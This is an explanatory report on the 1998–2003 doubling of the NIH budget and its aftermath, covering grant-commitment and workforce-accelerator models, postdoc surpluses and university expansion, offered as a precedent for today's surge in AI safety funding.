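# Sudden science funding surges, from the NIH budget doubling onward, as precedents for AI safety

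## What happened when the United States doubled its medical research budget?

Funding for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, is surging. American medical research had a similar surge a generation ago, and scientists and economists have argued ever since about how it affected the field.

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion. This increase is commonly called the doubling. Growth then stopped almost immediately, and by 2007 inflation had cut the budget's purchasing power by about a tenth. Critics have blamed the episode for a surplus of young researchers, fiercer competition for grants, more cautious research and universities that expanded beyond their means.

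### How the NIH pays for research

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, most of which focus on a particular field of health or biology. According to *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, nearly 82% of the 2023 budget went outside the agency, supporting more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 universities, medical schools and hospitals. About 11% paid for the agency's own laboratories.

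Congress sets the NIH budget each year, and the agency must commit most of the money before the fiscal year ends on 30 September. Between February and June 2025 it committed $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, but it caught up by the deadline and committed almost all the money in its one-year accounts.

The NIH's standard award, the R01 grant, supports a scientist's project for several years. The agency usually commits to the full term but pays each year's instalment out of that year's appropriation, so earlier commitments take up a large part of each new budget before any new proposal comes in. In 2025 it began allocating half the money for newly competing project grants to awards that it pays in full at the start. In the 2026 budget, Congress barred it from expanding this practice.

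Scientists propose the projects. Panels of other researchers, known as study sections, rank the proposals, and the agency funds as many of the highly ranked ones as it can afford. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) likened the arrangement to a decentralised market, because researchers who know their own specialty choose the topics, rather than a central planner. The NIH is the dominant buyer in that market, however. Private foundations and other agencies also fund biology, but most academic bioscientists' careers depend on winning the NIH's R01 grant. A scientist who wins one becomes a principal investigator, who holds the grant and runs the laboratory it pays for. Winning a renewal is often an unwritten condition of tenure.

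Principal investigators leave most of the hands-on work to doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates). A laboratory that receives more money therefore tends to hire more trainees, many of whom will later want laboratories and grants of their own. Universities also pay many medical researchers, including some senior ones, partly or wholly in soft money, which is salary that depends on winning grants.

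### The campaign and the choice of five years

*Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023) traces the idea of doubling the NIH budget to a 1993 editorial in *Science* by Harold Varmus, later President Clinton's NIH director, and two others. The editorial argued that NIH-funded scientists need not worry about practical applications, because drug and biotechnology companies had shown that they could develop the results of basic research. In the public campaign for the doubling, by contrast, universities, scientific societies and patients' groups argued that research would cut the economic cost of disease and support a growing industry. They tested their messages in opinion polls, placed them in newspapers across the country and recruited leading scientists to help make the case.

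The doubling had support from both parties in Congress. Republican Senator Arlen Specter and Democratic Senator Tom Harkin led the effort from start to finish, according to *Reforming NIH* in The New Atlantis. They took turns as chairman and senior minority member of the subcommittee that wrote the NIH budget, so a change of majority in the Senate made little difference. George W. Bush endorsed the goal during the 2000 presidential campaign and completed the doubling in office.

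It is less clear who chose the pace. Freeman and Van Reenen write that the coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years and that the Clinton administration preferred five. Reporting from the time fits this poorly. Whoever first proposed five years, Congress was insisting on it by the halfway point. For 2001 the administration asked for a rise of 5.6%, and Congress approved 14%, the third increase of that size in a row, according to Hollon's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*.

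A budget doubles in ten years if it grows by 7.2% a year, and in five if it grows by 14.9%. The NIH budget had already grown by 6.8% in 1997 and 7.3% in 1998, so doubling it in ten years would have meant continuing at about the same rate. Doubling it in five required the agency to find good uses for new money twice as fast as it was used to.

The NIH also had less than a full year to spend the money. Congress settled the 2001 budget in mid-December, eleven weeks into the fiscal year. The 2003 budget, with the largest increase of all, came nearly five months late, as Agres reported in *Final 2003 funding*. Sampat describes pressure throughout these years to distribute money quickly.

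### The budget from 1998 to 2026

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. The last two columns are adjusted for inflation using an index of biomedical research costs, which tracks what laboratories pay for staff, supplies and equipment.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billion) | Change on previous year | Budget in 2024 dollars ($ billion) | Real level (1998 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
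| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 | 100 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 | 111 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 | 122 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 | 135 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 | 149 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 | 168 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 | 167 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 | 164 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 | 157 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 | 154 |
| 2015 | 30.3 | +0.6% | 39.0 | 130 |
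| 2023 | 47.7 | +5.5% | 49.4 | 165 |
| 2026 | 47.5 | +1.0% | 45.1 | 151 |

After inflation, the budget less than doubled. Freeman and Van Reenen put the increase at 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and 66% on the biomedical index, which rose faster. (The more recent price data in the table imply 68%.) This was still much faster growth than the agency was used to. Its budget had grown by 40% after consumer inflation over the decade from 1987 to 1997.

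The Bush administration recommended a sharp slowdown once the doubling target was met, and Congress largely agreed. On Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, shrank by 0.1% in 2006 and did not grow in 2007. The 2006 cut was the first in cash terms since 1970. By 2007, real spending had fallen by 10.9%, as measured with the biomedical price index. The Congressional Research Service reports 2.2% growth in 2007 and a smaller real fall of 8.2% from the 2003 peak. Later revisions to the budget totals and the price index probably explain the difference. In both sets of figures, research costs rose faster than the budget for four years in a row.

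Few people had planned for the budget to fall behind inflation. Elias Zerhouni, the NIH director at the time, said that even the gloomiest forecasts had not included this. The number of principal investigators in the agency's own laboratories fell by 9%. The success rate for outside researchers, meaning the share of grant applications funded in a year, also fell.

In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen write that the fall in real spending largely undid the doubling. This overstates the reversal, because by their own numbers a rise of 66% followed by a fall of 10.9% left the budget 48% above where it began. The NIH also received more money in total than a steady ten-year doubling from the 1998 level would have supplied. It received about $248 billion between 1999 and 2008, before adjusting for inflation, compared with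 about $204 billion under the steady plan. The case against the doubling therefore has to rest on how unevenly the money arrived, and on the fact that laboratories and universities had planned for growth that then stopped.

The NIH's regular budget kept losing ground to inflation long after the first shock. A 2009 economic stimulus law gave the agency a separate, one-off sum of more than $10 billion, equal to a third of its regular budget that year and not included in the table. Automatic spending cuts helped reduce the regular budget by 5% in 2013. Its purchasing power reached its lowest point in 2015, 22.4% below the 2003 level but still 30% above the 1998 level. Congress then raised the budget by between 3% and 9% every year until 2023, which brought its purchasing power to within 1.7% of the 2003 peak but not back to it. Since 2023 the budget has been roughly flat in cash while costs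 have risen, and in 2026 it is 10.3% below the 2003 level in real terms.

For 2026, President Trump requested $27.9 billion for the NIH, a cut of 40.6% that would have returned it to roughly its 2004 budget in cash terms. Sekar and Angert (2025) calculated in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* that the request was 47.3% below the 2003 peak in real terms. That is below the 1996 level, so the cut would have undone the doubling, which the freeze after 2003 did not do. Congress rejected the request and in February 2026 enacted $47.5 billion, a rise of 1%.

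The budget for 2027 was still unsettled in early December 2026. The administration had again requested deep cuts across civilian research, while the Senate's bills kept most such accounts close to their 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved an extra $100 million for the NIH, which the lobbying group ACT for NIH (2026) welcomed, but that is an increase of about 0.2% and would be another cut after inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 16 November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Part of the argument is now about who controls the grants. Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) describes senators of both parties drafting language to keep the White House from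 politically influencing individual grants.

### Surge, stop or older trends

Critics blame the episode for four connected effects. Laboratories took on more trainees than the field could later employ. Those trainees and the enlarged universities then submitted more grant applications, just as fewer grants became available. Competition became so intense that some scientists call it hypercompetition, meaning rivalry for grants and posts that harms the research it is supposed to select. Applicants who feared rejection had reason to propose safe projects. Universities had also enlarged their medical centres and hired staff on grant money, and grants no longer covered those commitments.

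Several of the trends plausibly blamed on the doubling were well under way before 1998, so it may not have caused them. The number of postdocs had been climbing quickly since the early 1980s. The life sciences had 0.54 postdocs for every tenured faculty member in 1987 and 0.77 by 1999, when the doubling had barely begun. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%, so the imbalance worsened much more slowly than in the previous decade. The average age at which scientists win their first R01 had also been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen are critical of the doubling but do not blame it for this. They fault the NIH for having a great deal of new money and not using it to improve the prospects of young scientists.

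Others put more weight on the system that received the money. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum, a former vice president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation who studies scientists' careers, was an early critic who in 2008 blamed the structure of NIH funding. The structural argument is roughly that grants pay for trainees, who later apply for grants themselves, and the growing number of applicants is used to justify another increase, which pays for more trainees. *The Biomedical Workforce in the US* calls this a positive feedback and looks for ways to dampen it. If that is right, a faster rise in funding speeds up the loop, and a slower one only delays the squeeze on applicants. Teitelbaum has also described the years from 1998 to 2008 as the latest in a series of booms and busts that do most harm to people early in their careers. The two criticisms are consistent, because a system that relies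 on constant growth will suffer badly whenever growth stops.

Sampat takes a middle position, arguing that the doubling did little to repair long-standing flaws in the funding system and may have made them worse. Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health* also takes a middle position, arguing that federal funding policy aggravated structural problems that were evident well before Congress committed to the doubling. Any such harm is hard to quantify because nobody knows how the field would have developed on a steadier budget.

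Separating the effects of the surge from those of the stop is even harder, because they happened only once, in one agency, one right after the other. Some slowdown was inevitable, since growth at the pace of the doubling would have taken the budget past $100 billion by 2013. But Congress chose to let the budget fall behind inflation. If it had kept up with research costs after 2003, the trainees hired during the surge would still have faced a field that had stopped growing, but their supervisors would not have been losing grants at the same time. The value of the precedent depends on how much of the damage would have remained in that case, because a funder who can avoid the stop may have little to fear from the surge or a great deal.

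Timing can partly separate the effects of the doubling from the effects of its end. Harm that appeared before 2003 cannot have been caused by the end of the doubling, and a trend that has continued at the same slope since the 1980s has little to do with either. But timing is an unreliable guide for anything that involves training, which in biomedicine typically takes more than ten years. A student drawn into graduate school by the boom in 2000 would have been looking for a permanent post around 2010, when the budget had been losing value for most of a decade.

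## Why does a jump in funding lead to a fall in new grants?

Even when a research budget stays at its peak, it can fund fewer new grants than the year before, and newly trained scientists can find fewer openings while the field employs more people than ever. Grants and careers last longer than a budget year, so existing grants take up most of each year's money and existing staff hold most of the posts. Newcomers get the remainder, which varies far more than the total.

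### The arithmetic of four-year grants

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, built a deliberately simple model of the effect on grants. An agency gives only four-year grants and pays each one in four equal yearly instalments. Before it can award anything new, it owes instalments on the grants it made in the previous three years. If B(y) is the budget in year y, and F(y) is the money available that year for new grants, then:

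F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

If the budget has been $10 billion for a long time, $7.5 billion of it goes to old grants each year and $2.5 billion to new ones.

Now suppose the budget rises to $12.5 billion in 2000, for one year only. The agency still owes $7.5 billion on old grants, so it has $5 billion for new ones, twice the usual amount. In 2001 the budget is back to $10 billion, but the agency owes $5 billion on the grants it made in 2000 and $2.5 billion on those from each of the two years before. These payments use up the whole budget, so the agency makes no new grants. New awards return to $2.5 billion in 2002 and 2003. When the grants from 2000 expire, the agency can make $5 billion of new awards in 2004, which again leaves no money for new grants in 2005. In the model this cycle repeats every four years indefinitely.

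Even if the budget had stayed at $12.5 billion, new awards would have halved in 2001, to $2.5 billion, and stayed there until 2004. Compared with before the increase, the agency would have had a budget a quarter larger for those three years but no additional money for new grants.

Rearranging the equation shows why. Last year's budget paid for four years' worth of grants, and only the oldest of these have now expired. This year's money for new grants is therefore the amount those expired grants release, plus any increase in the budget since last year:

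F(y) = F(y−4) + [B(y) − B(y−1)]

A budget increase adds money for new grants in the year it arrives. The next year, that money is committed to continuing those grants, and it becomes available again only when they end after four years. Once the budget stops growing, the money for new grants returns to what it was four years earlier.

Larson and colleagues derive a general rule from this. If an agency spends a steady amount A on new grants each year, and grants last τ years on average, it also pays A × (τ − 1) each year for older grants, so its budget is B = Aτ. If the budget then changes by X%, payments on older grants stay the same and the whole change falls on new awards. Because B is τ times A, new awards change by τX%. With four-year grants, a 10% increase in the budget raises new awards by 40%. Grants can vary in length, because only the mean matters for this first effect.

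The same multiplier applies to cuts. If grants last four years, a cut of 7.8%, the size of the automatic cuts expected for 2013 when Larson and colleagues were writing, would remove 31% of the money for new grants. A cut of more than 25% would leave the funder unable to pay what it had already promised. Longer grants give scientists more security but make the swings larger. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention often makes five-year awards, for which the multiplier is five.

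### Three ways to double a budget

Larson and colleagues then modeled a budget that doubled from $10 billion in 1998 to $20 billion in 2003 and stayed there. They compared annual increases of $2 billion, annual growth of 14.9%, and a path they adjusted by hand to soften the shock, with small increases first and larger ones later. The table shows the money for new grants in billions of dollars.

| Path | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | First-year rise | Fall in 2004 |
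|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 80% | 31% |
| Equal growth | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 59% | 36% |
| Adjusted by hand | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 40% | 25% |

If the budget rises in equal steps, applicants see one large improvement in 1999 and then none for three years, although the budget grows by another $6 billion. In 2003 the grants from 1999 expire as the last increase arrives, so new awards jump again. In 2004 the budget doesn't rise, and new awards fall back to their 2000 level. Larson and colleagues call the first jump "early euphoria" and the later drop a "severe hangover". They imagine heads of department responding to the jump by asking for more staff, students and buildings, which the university then has to support when new awards fall.

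Even after falling from their peak, new awards on the equal-steps path are still 80% above their 1998 level in 2004. Over each later four-year cycle they average $5 billion, twice the original amount, so in this model a doubled budget eventually funds twice as many new grants. The people hurt by the fall are those who expected later years to be like 1999 or 2003.

In theory, a funder can double its budget in five years without any fall in new grants. Larson and colleagues used a computer to search for the budgets that would minimise the largest rise and the largest fall, counting both equally. The best path had a small first increase, three large ones and a smaller last one. On that path, new awards rise from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, then to $5 billion, and stay there. But to follow it, Congress would have had to know in 1998 exactly when and at what level the budget would level off,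 then stick to the plan through five yearly budgets.

Varying the length of grants also helps. If the agency keeps the equal steps but starts mixing three-, four- and five-year grants in 1999, it can reduce the fall from 31% to 2%. The first-year jump stays at 80%, because it depends on commitments already made. The agency could also reduce the jump to 23%, but only if it started the mix in 1995, four years before the first increase in its budget.

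### How well the model fits the NIH

The NIH's spending on research project grants, a category that includes the R01, rose from $7.7 billion in 1998 to $13.8 billion in 2003. Larson and colleagues also report how much of the money went to new grants. The table compares the yearly changes with those in the model.

| Year | Model, equal steps | Model, equal growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | +80% | +59% | +31% |
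| 2000 | 0% | +6% | +16% |
| 2001 | 0% | +6% | +4% |
| 2002 | 0% | +7% | +5% |
| 2003 | +44% | +38% | +10% |
| 2004 | −31% | −36% | +2% |
| 2005 | 0% | +6% | −5% |

The actual figures roughly followed the predicted pattern, but the swings were far smaller than in the model. New-grant money jumped in the first year, grew slowly in 2001 and 2002 while the total was still rising fast, picked up when the 1999 grants expired, and then stalled.

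Spending on project grants rose by 13% in 1999, which by the rule should have raised new awards by 52%. The actual rise was 31%. Part of the difference arises because the rule assumes a previously flat budget, and the NIH's had been growing by about 7% a year. If spending on project grants had been growing at that rate too, the same equation gives a first-year rise in new awards of about 29%.

The absence of a crash in 2004 is harder to explain. The NIH budget still grew by 3.2% that year, enough to cancel about 30% of the predicted fall. From the middle of the doubling onward, many NIH institutes had also used the new money to start large team projects, often at several million dollars each, as Jeremy Berg describes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. Berg, who directed one of those institutes from 2003 to 2011, says the programmes let the NIH try new ways of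 supporting science and kept success rates from rising far enough above normal to become a political problem.

The number of grants fell much more sharply than the money for them. On Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, the NIH made 6,327 R01 and equivalent awards in 1998 and 7,450 in 2003, but only 6,061 in 2006, fewer than before the doubling even though the budget was twice as large. Old commitments alone cannot explain this, since new awards in the model stay well above their starting level. The average new R01 award also rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006, so each new grant used far more of the money left after those commitments.

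Longer periods provide better evidence for the model. Berg ran a version of it on NIH budgets from 1990 onward, assuming that every grant lasted four years and that its cost rose with the price of research. It reproduced even small yearly changes in the number of new awards, except between 2000 and 2006, when the team projects were distorting the count. Berg then used the budgets of the two previous years to estimate the number of applications and predict success rates. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the real ones and included the sharp drop after the doubling. The NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases now gives applicants much the same explanation in *Consider a Conceptual Approach to the NIH Budget and Success Rates*. It credits the 2012 paper and explains that existing commitments can amplify, limit or delay the effect of a budget change.

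The model's four-year cycle never ends, and one NIH institute has had a similar cycle for decades. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences switched most of its project grants from five years to four in the early 1990s. The last five-year grants and the first four-year grants ended together, which left the institute with money for an unusually large group of new ones. Those kept its commitments high for three years and then expired together too. The cycle was still running about twenty years after the switch, when the institute's director, Jon Lorsch, described it in *Funding Trends and Factors Affecting Success Rate* (2014).

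This also complicates the case against the doubling. The institute's commitments dipped in 2007 and 2011, and counting back in four-year steps gives 2003 and 1999, the two years when new-grant money jumped across the NIH. Some of this institute's 1999 jump would probably have happened even without the doubling. But it is only one of the NIH's 27 institutes and centers, and it is unclear how many others were on the same cycle.

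### The same arithmetic for people

Freeman and Van Reenen apply similar reasoning to scientists, using what economists call the accelerator model of investment. A company that wants to produce more buys a lot of machines quickly. Once it has enough, it only replaces those that wear out, so its orders for machines collapse just when its output is highest. For a research workforce the equation is:

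K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)K(t−1)

Here K(t) is the number of scientists doing research in year t, I(t) is the number who enter that year, and δ is the proportion who retire or leave for other reasons.

A field of 1,000 scientists that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. Suppose a surge in funding lets it grow by 100 a year for five years, to 1,500. In the first year it needs 150 entrants, 50 to replace those who leave and 100 to grow. By the fifth year it needs 170, because more people leave a larger field. Once growth stops, it needs only 75 a year to stay at 1,500. Openings have fallen by 56%, even though the field is 50% larger than before the surge and nobody has lost a job.

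The multiplier works as it does for grants, but with the average length of a career instead of the length of a grant. If 5% leave each year, the average stay is 20 years, so a 10% expansion from a steady state raises the number of entrants by 200%, from 50 to 150. The number of entrants is therefore much more sensitive to growth than the number of new grants, for which the multiplier was only four. The drop after a surge is larger when people stay longer. If only 2% left each year, the end of the same surge would reduce openings from 128 to 30, a fall of 77%. Slower growth makes the drop smaller. If the original field took ten years to reach 1,500, openings would fall by 39% at the end. Freeman and Van Reenen use this model to argue for gradual growth, but their argument also needs an assumption about the costs of rapid expansion.

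Because training takes years, the fall in openings creates a surplus of scientists. If universities have expanded to produce 170 scientists a year by the end of the surge, and the field then needs 75 a year, each graduating class has 95 too many. Universities can admit fewer students straight away, but the students and postdocs already in training will keep entering the job market for years.

The end of the surge was harsher in biomedicine than in the example because the field shrank. The number of principal investigators on NIH project grants rose during the doubling and then declined gradually until 2015, according to *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*. If the imaginary field of 1,500 shrank by even 1% a year, openings for newcomers in the first year would drop from 75 to 60.

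The two mechanisms also reinforce each other. People hired during the surge apply for grants a few years later, when new grants are already becoming scarcer. Berg found that NIH applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. *Research Funding*, a 2006 paper by the directors of three NIH institutes, describes demand taking off in 2003, just as the budget reached a plateau. Neither model explains how strongly applicants respond, and Berg had to estimate this from past behaviour.

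### What the models leave out

Both models assume that a funder must spend each year's money in that year. This is roughly true of the NIH, which cannot carry over its regular budget, as *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* notes. In the example of a single year at $12.5 billion, a funder able to save could set aside the extra $2.5 billion and spend it on additional four-year grants, at $625 million a year. New awards would rise by 25% in 2000 and return to normal in 2001, with no year in which applicants got nothing.

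Paying for grants in full at the start has a similar effect, because it leaves later budgets no instalments to pay. A funder that always did this would have a multiplier of one, so a 10% larger budget would pay for 10% more new grants. But switching to upfront payment reduces the number of new grants during the transition. Berg points out that a four-year grant paid upfront uses about four times as much of the current year's money, so it displaces three others.

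The NIH's recent use of upfront payment shows how large this effect can be. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2026) reported that new and competing awards, those that had to win funding in that year's competition, fell by 19% in 2025 even though the agency committed its whole budget. Money for project grants paid upfront had more than doubled, to an estimated $2.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* also judged upfront payment a likely contributor to the fall. In 2026 the number of competitive awards recovered to 2% below its 2024 level. Some recovery was to be expected, since the grants paid upfront in 2025 needed no money from the 2026 budget, but the NIH also moved more of its upfront money into small two-year grants.

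Real grants also vary in length, so those awarded together do not all expire together. This should make later echoes weaker than in the model, but it does not reduce the first jump, which depends only on the mean length.

A funder can also cut existing grants to make room for new ones. In 2006 the NIH cut its payments on continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings to support new researchers. If continuing grants take three-quarters of the money, that cut frees enough to increase new awards by about 7%. The NIH had been reluctant to do this. In 2002, when the National Cancer Institute was planning for slower growth, its director told CancerNetwork that the thinking was to keep paying for existing awards. That protects laboratories in the middle of a project, but new applicants then have to absorb the whole adjustment.

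Inflation makes the outcome worse than either model predicts. A budget that stays flat in dollars buys less research each year, so even after the echoes die away it supports fewer grants of the same real value. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that the administration's request for 2007, almost the same as the 2006 budget, would have paid for about 650 fewer project grants.

The models also leave out whether scientists see the stop coming. In the example, openings would still fall from 170 to 75, but foresight could change how many people had trained for them. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* concludes that biomedical scientists, and postdocs in particular, did not predict the size or speed of the doubling. Its end should have been easier to predict, since the five-year target was public. In June 2001, with two large increases still to come,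 Science's *NIH Prays for a Soft Landing After Its Doubling Ride Ends* reported that the number of new grants might not grow at all in 2002, because existing grants would take up most of the budget.

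## Did universities train and build more than they could support?

Universities trained more biomedical scientists than academic research could employ, but they had been doing so since the 1970s. The doubling made the surplus larger, and many of the extra scientists finished their training after funding had stopped growing. It is harder to tell whether universities also built too many laboratories, but they did take on debts and salary commitments that relied on grants continuing to increase.

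### How grants multiply trainees

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the presidential adviser whose report *Science: The Endless Frontier* shaped American research funding, proposed that the government train young scientists through fellowships. In her history of what followed, also called *The Endless Frontier*, the economist Paula Stephan describes how professors instead learned to include students and postdocs in their own grant proposals. By the 1960s doctoral programmes served less to build a research workforce than to staff laboratories and classrooms.

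The arrangement perpetuates itself because trainees do the experiments for papers that help their supervisor win the next grant, and some trainees later apply for grants of their own. In a field of constant size, each principal investigator needs only one successor, but one who trains a new PhD every two years for thirty years produces fifteen. Stephan likens this to a pyramid scheme because professors recruit students with an implicit promise of a research career, which they can keep only while the number of research jobs grows fast enough.

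The loop also continues when money is short, as the pharmacologist Henry Bourne argued in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs* (2013). A laboratory facing tougher competition has even more reason to hire cheap, capable people who will help it publish. Between 1979 and 2009, the number of biomedical graduate students supported by NIH research grants rose from about 8,000 to 25,500, while the number on NIH training grants, which universities win specifically to teach, rose only from 4,500 to 5,800. Research grants account for about two-thirds of the growth in student numbers, and the NIH awards them to projects without deciding how many scientists the country will need. In 2012, an NIH working group still could not say how many students the research grants were supporting or what became of them.

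In 1998, before the doubling got under way, a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Shirley Tilghman reported that universities were already producing more life-science PhDs than there were jobs for independent researchers. It asked universities to restrain the growth of their doctoral programmes and to tell applicants what careers earlier graduates had found. Universities did neither, according to Stephan, because they and their professors gained from the existing system and the committee had no way to change that. *The Biomedical Workforce in the US* likewise concludes that any remedy must change incentives, and predicts that Congress and professors will stand in the way.

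### What the doubling added

Biomedical PhD programmes increased their admissions by 23% over the five years of the doubling, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. The number of postdocs grew only slightly faster than the number of senior faculty during the doubling, which would have raised the ratio of postdocs to tenured life-science faculty from 0.77 to roughly 0.80. Had the ratio kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have reached about 0.85 by 2003. But Freeman and Van Reenen show that the number of principal investigators in biomedical laboratories barely changed while the number of postdocs rose quickly, so the imbalance looks worse if postdocs are compared only with people who run laboratories.

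Early on, foreign-born scientists filled many of the new postdoc positions, and about half of them had trained outside the United States. An American university takes six or seven years to produce a PhD, and a laboratory that won a grant in 1999 could not wait that long.

Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, argue that the doubling first raised the demand for postdocs and then raised the supply by even more. American universities awarded about 8,500 life-science doctorates every year from 1998 to 2004. The number began to climb only after that, reaching about 12,000 by 2012. The share of new PhDs who graduated without a definite job rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012. Among those who had a position lined up, the share going into postdocs rose from 60.9% in 1998 to a peak of 70% in 2010.

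The doubling probably explains only part of this increase. A biomedical PhD took about seven and a half years in 1998, so most students who started during the doubling would have graduated between about 2005 and 2011. Many of the 2012 graduates must have started after the budget stopped growing. A 23% rise in admissions would also have produced only roughly 2,000 of the 3,500 extra doctorates a year, if the additional students graduated at the usual rate. Universities seem to have kept enlarging their programmes after 2003, as one would expect if Bourne is right about the loop.

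Life-science PhDs would have had a difficult time around 2010 even without the doubling, because other changes were making faculty jobs harder to get. Mandatory retirement for professors ended in 1994, and a simulation that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite links this to a fall of about 20% in the hiring of younger scientists into tenure-track posts. The recession that began in 2007 gave older professors another reason to stay on and encouraged more people to enrol in graduate school.

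### Longer waits, but no more papers per person

Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, tried to isolate what the doubling did to individual postdocs. They took 3,669 postdocs from the 1995, 2001 and 2003 rounds of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a national survey of people with American PhDs. Because NIH money goes mainly to biomedicine, they could use postdocs in other fields as a comparison group. They estimated:

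y = β0 + β1B + β2D + β3(B × D) + controls

Here y is an outcome, such as months spent in the current post. B is 1 for a biomedical postdoc and 0 for anyone else, and D is 0 in 1995 and 1 in 2001 and 2003. β1 measures the baseline difference between biomedicine and other fields, and β2 measures the change over time shared by all fields. β3 is the additional change in biomedicine, which the three researchers attribute to the doubling. The controls include age, sex, family, working hours and university rank.

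On this estimate, the doubling added about six months to the time biomedical postdocs had spent in their current post, a large effect given the average of 27.5 months across the whole sample. The time since their PhDs rose by about four months. The number of articles and conference papers per person did not change significantly.

The averages conceal large differences by citizenship:

| Group | Number in sample | Change in months in current post | Change in articles per person |
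|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 2,693 | +8.0 | Not significant |
| Permanent residents | 492 | Not significant | +44% |
| Temporary visa holders | 479 | −5.7 (weak evidence) | Not significant |

Hur and colleagues attribute the result for citizens to extra money that let supervisors keep people they had already trained and let postdocs hold out longer for a faculty job. Visa holders have less freedom to wait, since one common work visa, the H-1B, has a six-year limit. The gain among permanent residents is harder to interpret. They may be unusually able and determined, having chosen to emigrate and obtained a green card, but the sample included only 492 of them.

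The six-month figure may be too high. In the raw averages, time spent as a postdoc rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two months in other fields, so a third of the gap comes from the fall in other fields. Stephan describes internet companies hiring engineers and physical scientists aggressively in the late 1990s, which could easily have drawn people out of postdocs in those fields. Only one survey predates the doubling, so there is also no way to check whether biomedical postdocs were already getting longer relative to those in other fields.

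The survey also leaves out everyone with a foreign PhD, so it misses many of the people who filled the new posts. In 2017 it counted 18,400 postdocs at academic institutions, while universities reported 66,733.

### Where the extra scientists went

In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s to find academic research positions. A later study that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite found that 17% of postdocs eventually held tenure-track posts. These figures count different kinds of jobs, and much of the decline came before 1998. A 1981 National Research Council report was already titled *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*. But Kahn and Ginther also found a sharp drop after 2000 in the share of people with American PhDs who reached faculty posts within ten years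 of graduating.

Very few of the others ended up without work. The NIH working group estimated what 128,000 people with biomedical PhDs were doing in 2009, and Bourne reproduces its figures:

| Work in 2009 | Share |
|---|---|
| Academic research or teaching | 43% |
| Research in industry | 18% |
| Research in government | 6% |
| Other work related to science | 18% |
| Work unrelated to science | 13% |
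| Unemployed | 2% |

Bourne considers this a scandalous waste and thinks about 85% of PhDs should be doing research ten years after they graduate. He calculates that only 37% of the students who start a doctorate become researchers. That figure is probably too low, because he compares the 9,000 people who received PhDs in 2009 with the 16,000 who started that year. The 2009 graduates most likely came from smaller entering classes, so fewer students had dropped out than the comparison implies.

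Many scientists and administrators reply that training that leads to a job in industry is not wasted. That is plainly true of the 18% who do research for companies, and a doctorate may also be useful to a patent lawyer or a science journalist. The working group wanted PhD programmes to prepare students for such careers. Bourne regards this as an excuse for recruiting more laboratory workers. Stephan objects that there are cheaper ways to train a schoolteacher, a venture capitalist or a pharmaceutical sales representative, and that PhD students give up years of better pay.

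Earnings offer a partial test, since employers should pay more for extra training if they value it. Kahn and Ginther compared biomedical PhDs who took postdocs with those who skipped them. The postdocs started with stronger research records, yet they later earned substantially less. Diethorn and Marschke found that this penalty arises when people move into jobs that don't use what they learned as postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom see an emerging consensus in these and similar studies that a postdoc harms the careers of people who end up outside academia.

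This evidence casts doubt on the value of a postdoc, but much less on the value of a PhD, because everyone in the comparison had a doctorate. A student who joined a drug company straight after the PhD may have used the training well. The people who lost most had spent years as postdocs and then left academia anyway, and the doubling seems to have made postdocs longer.

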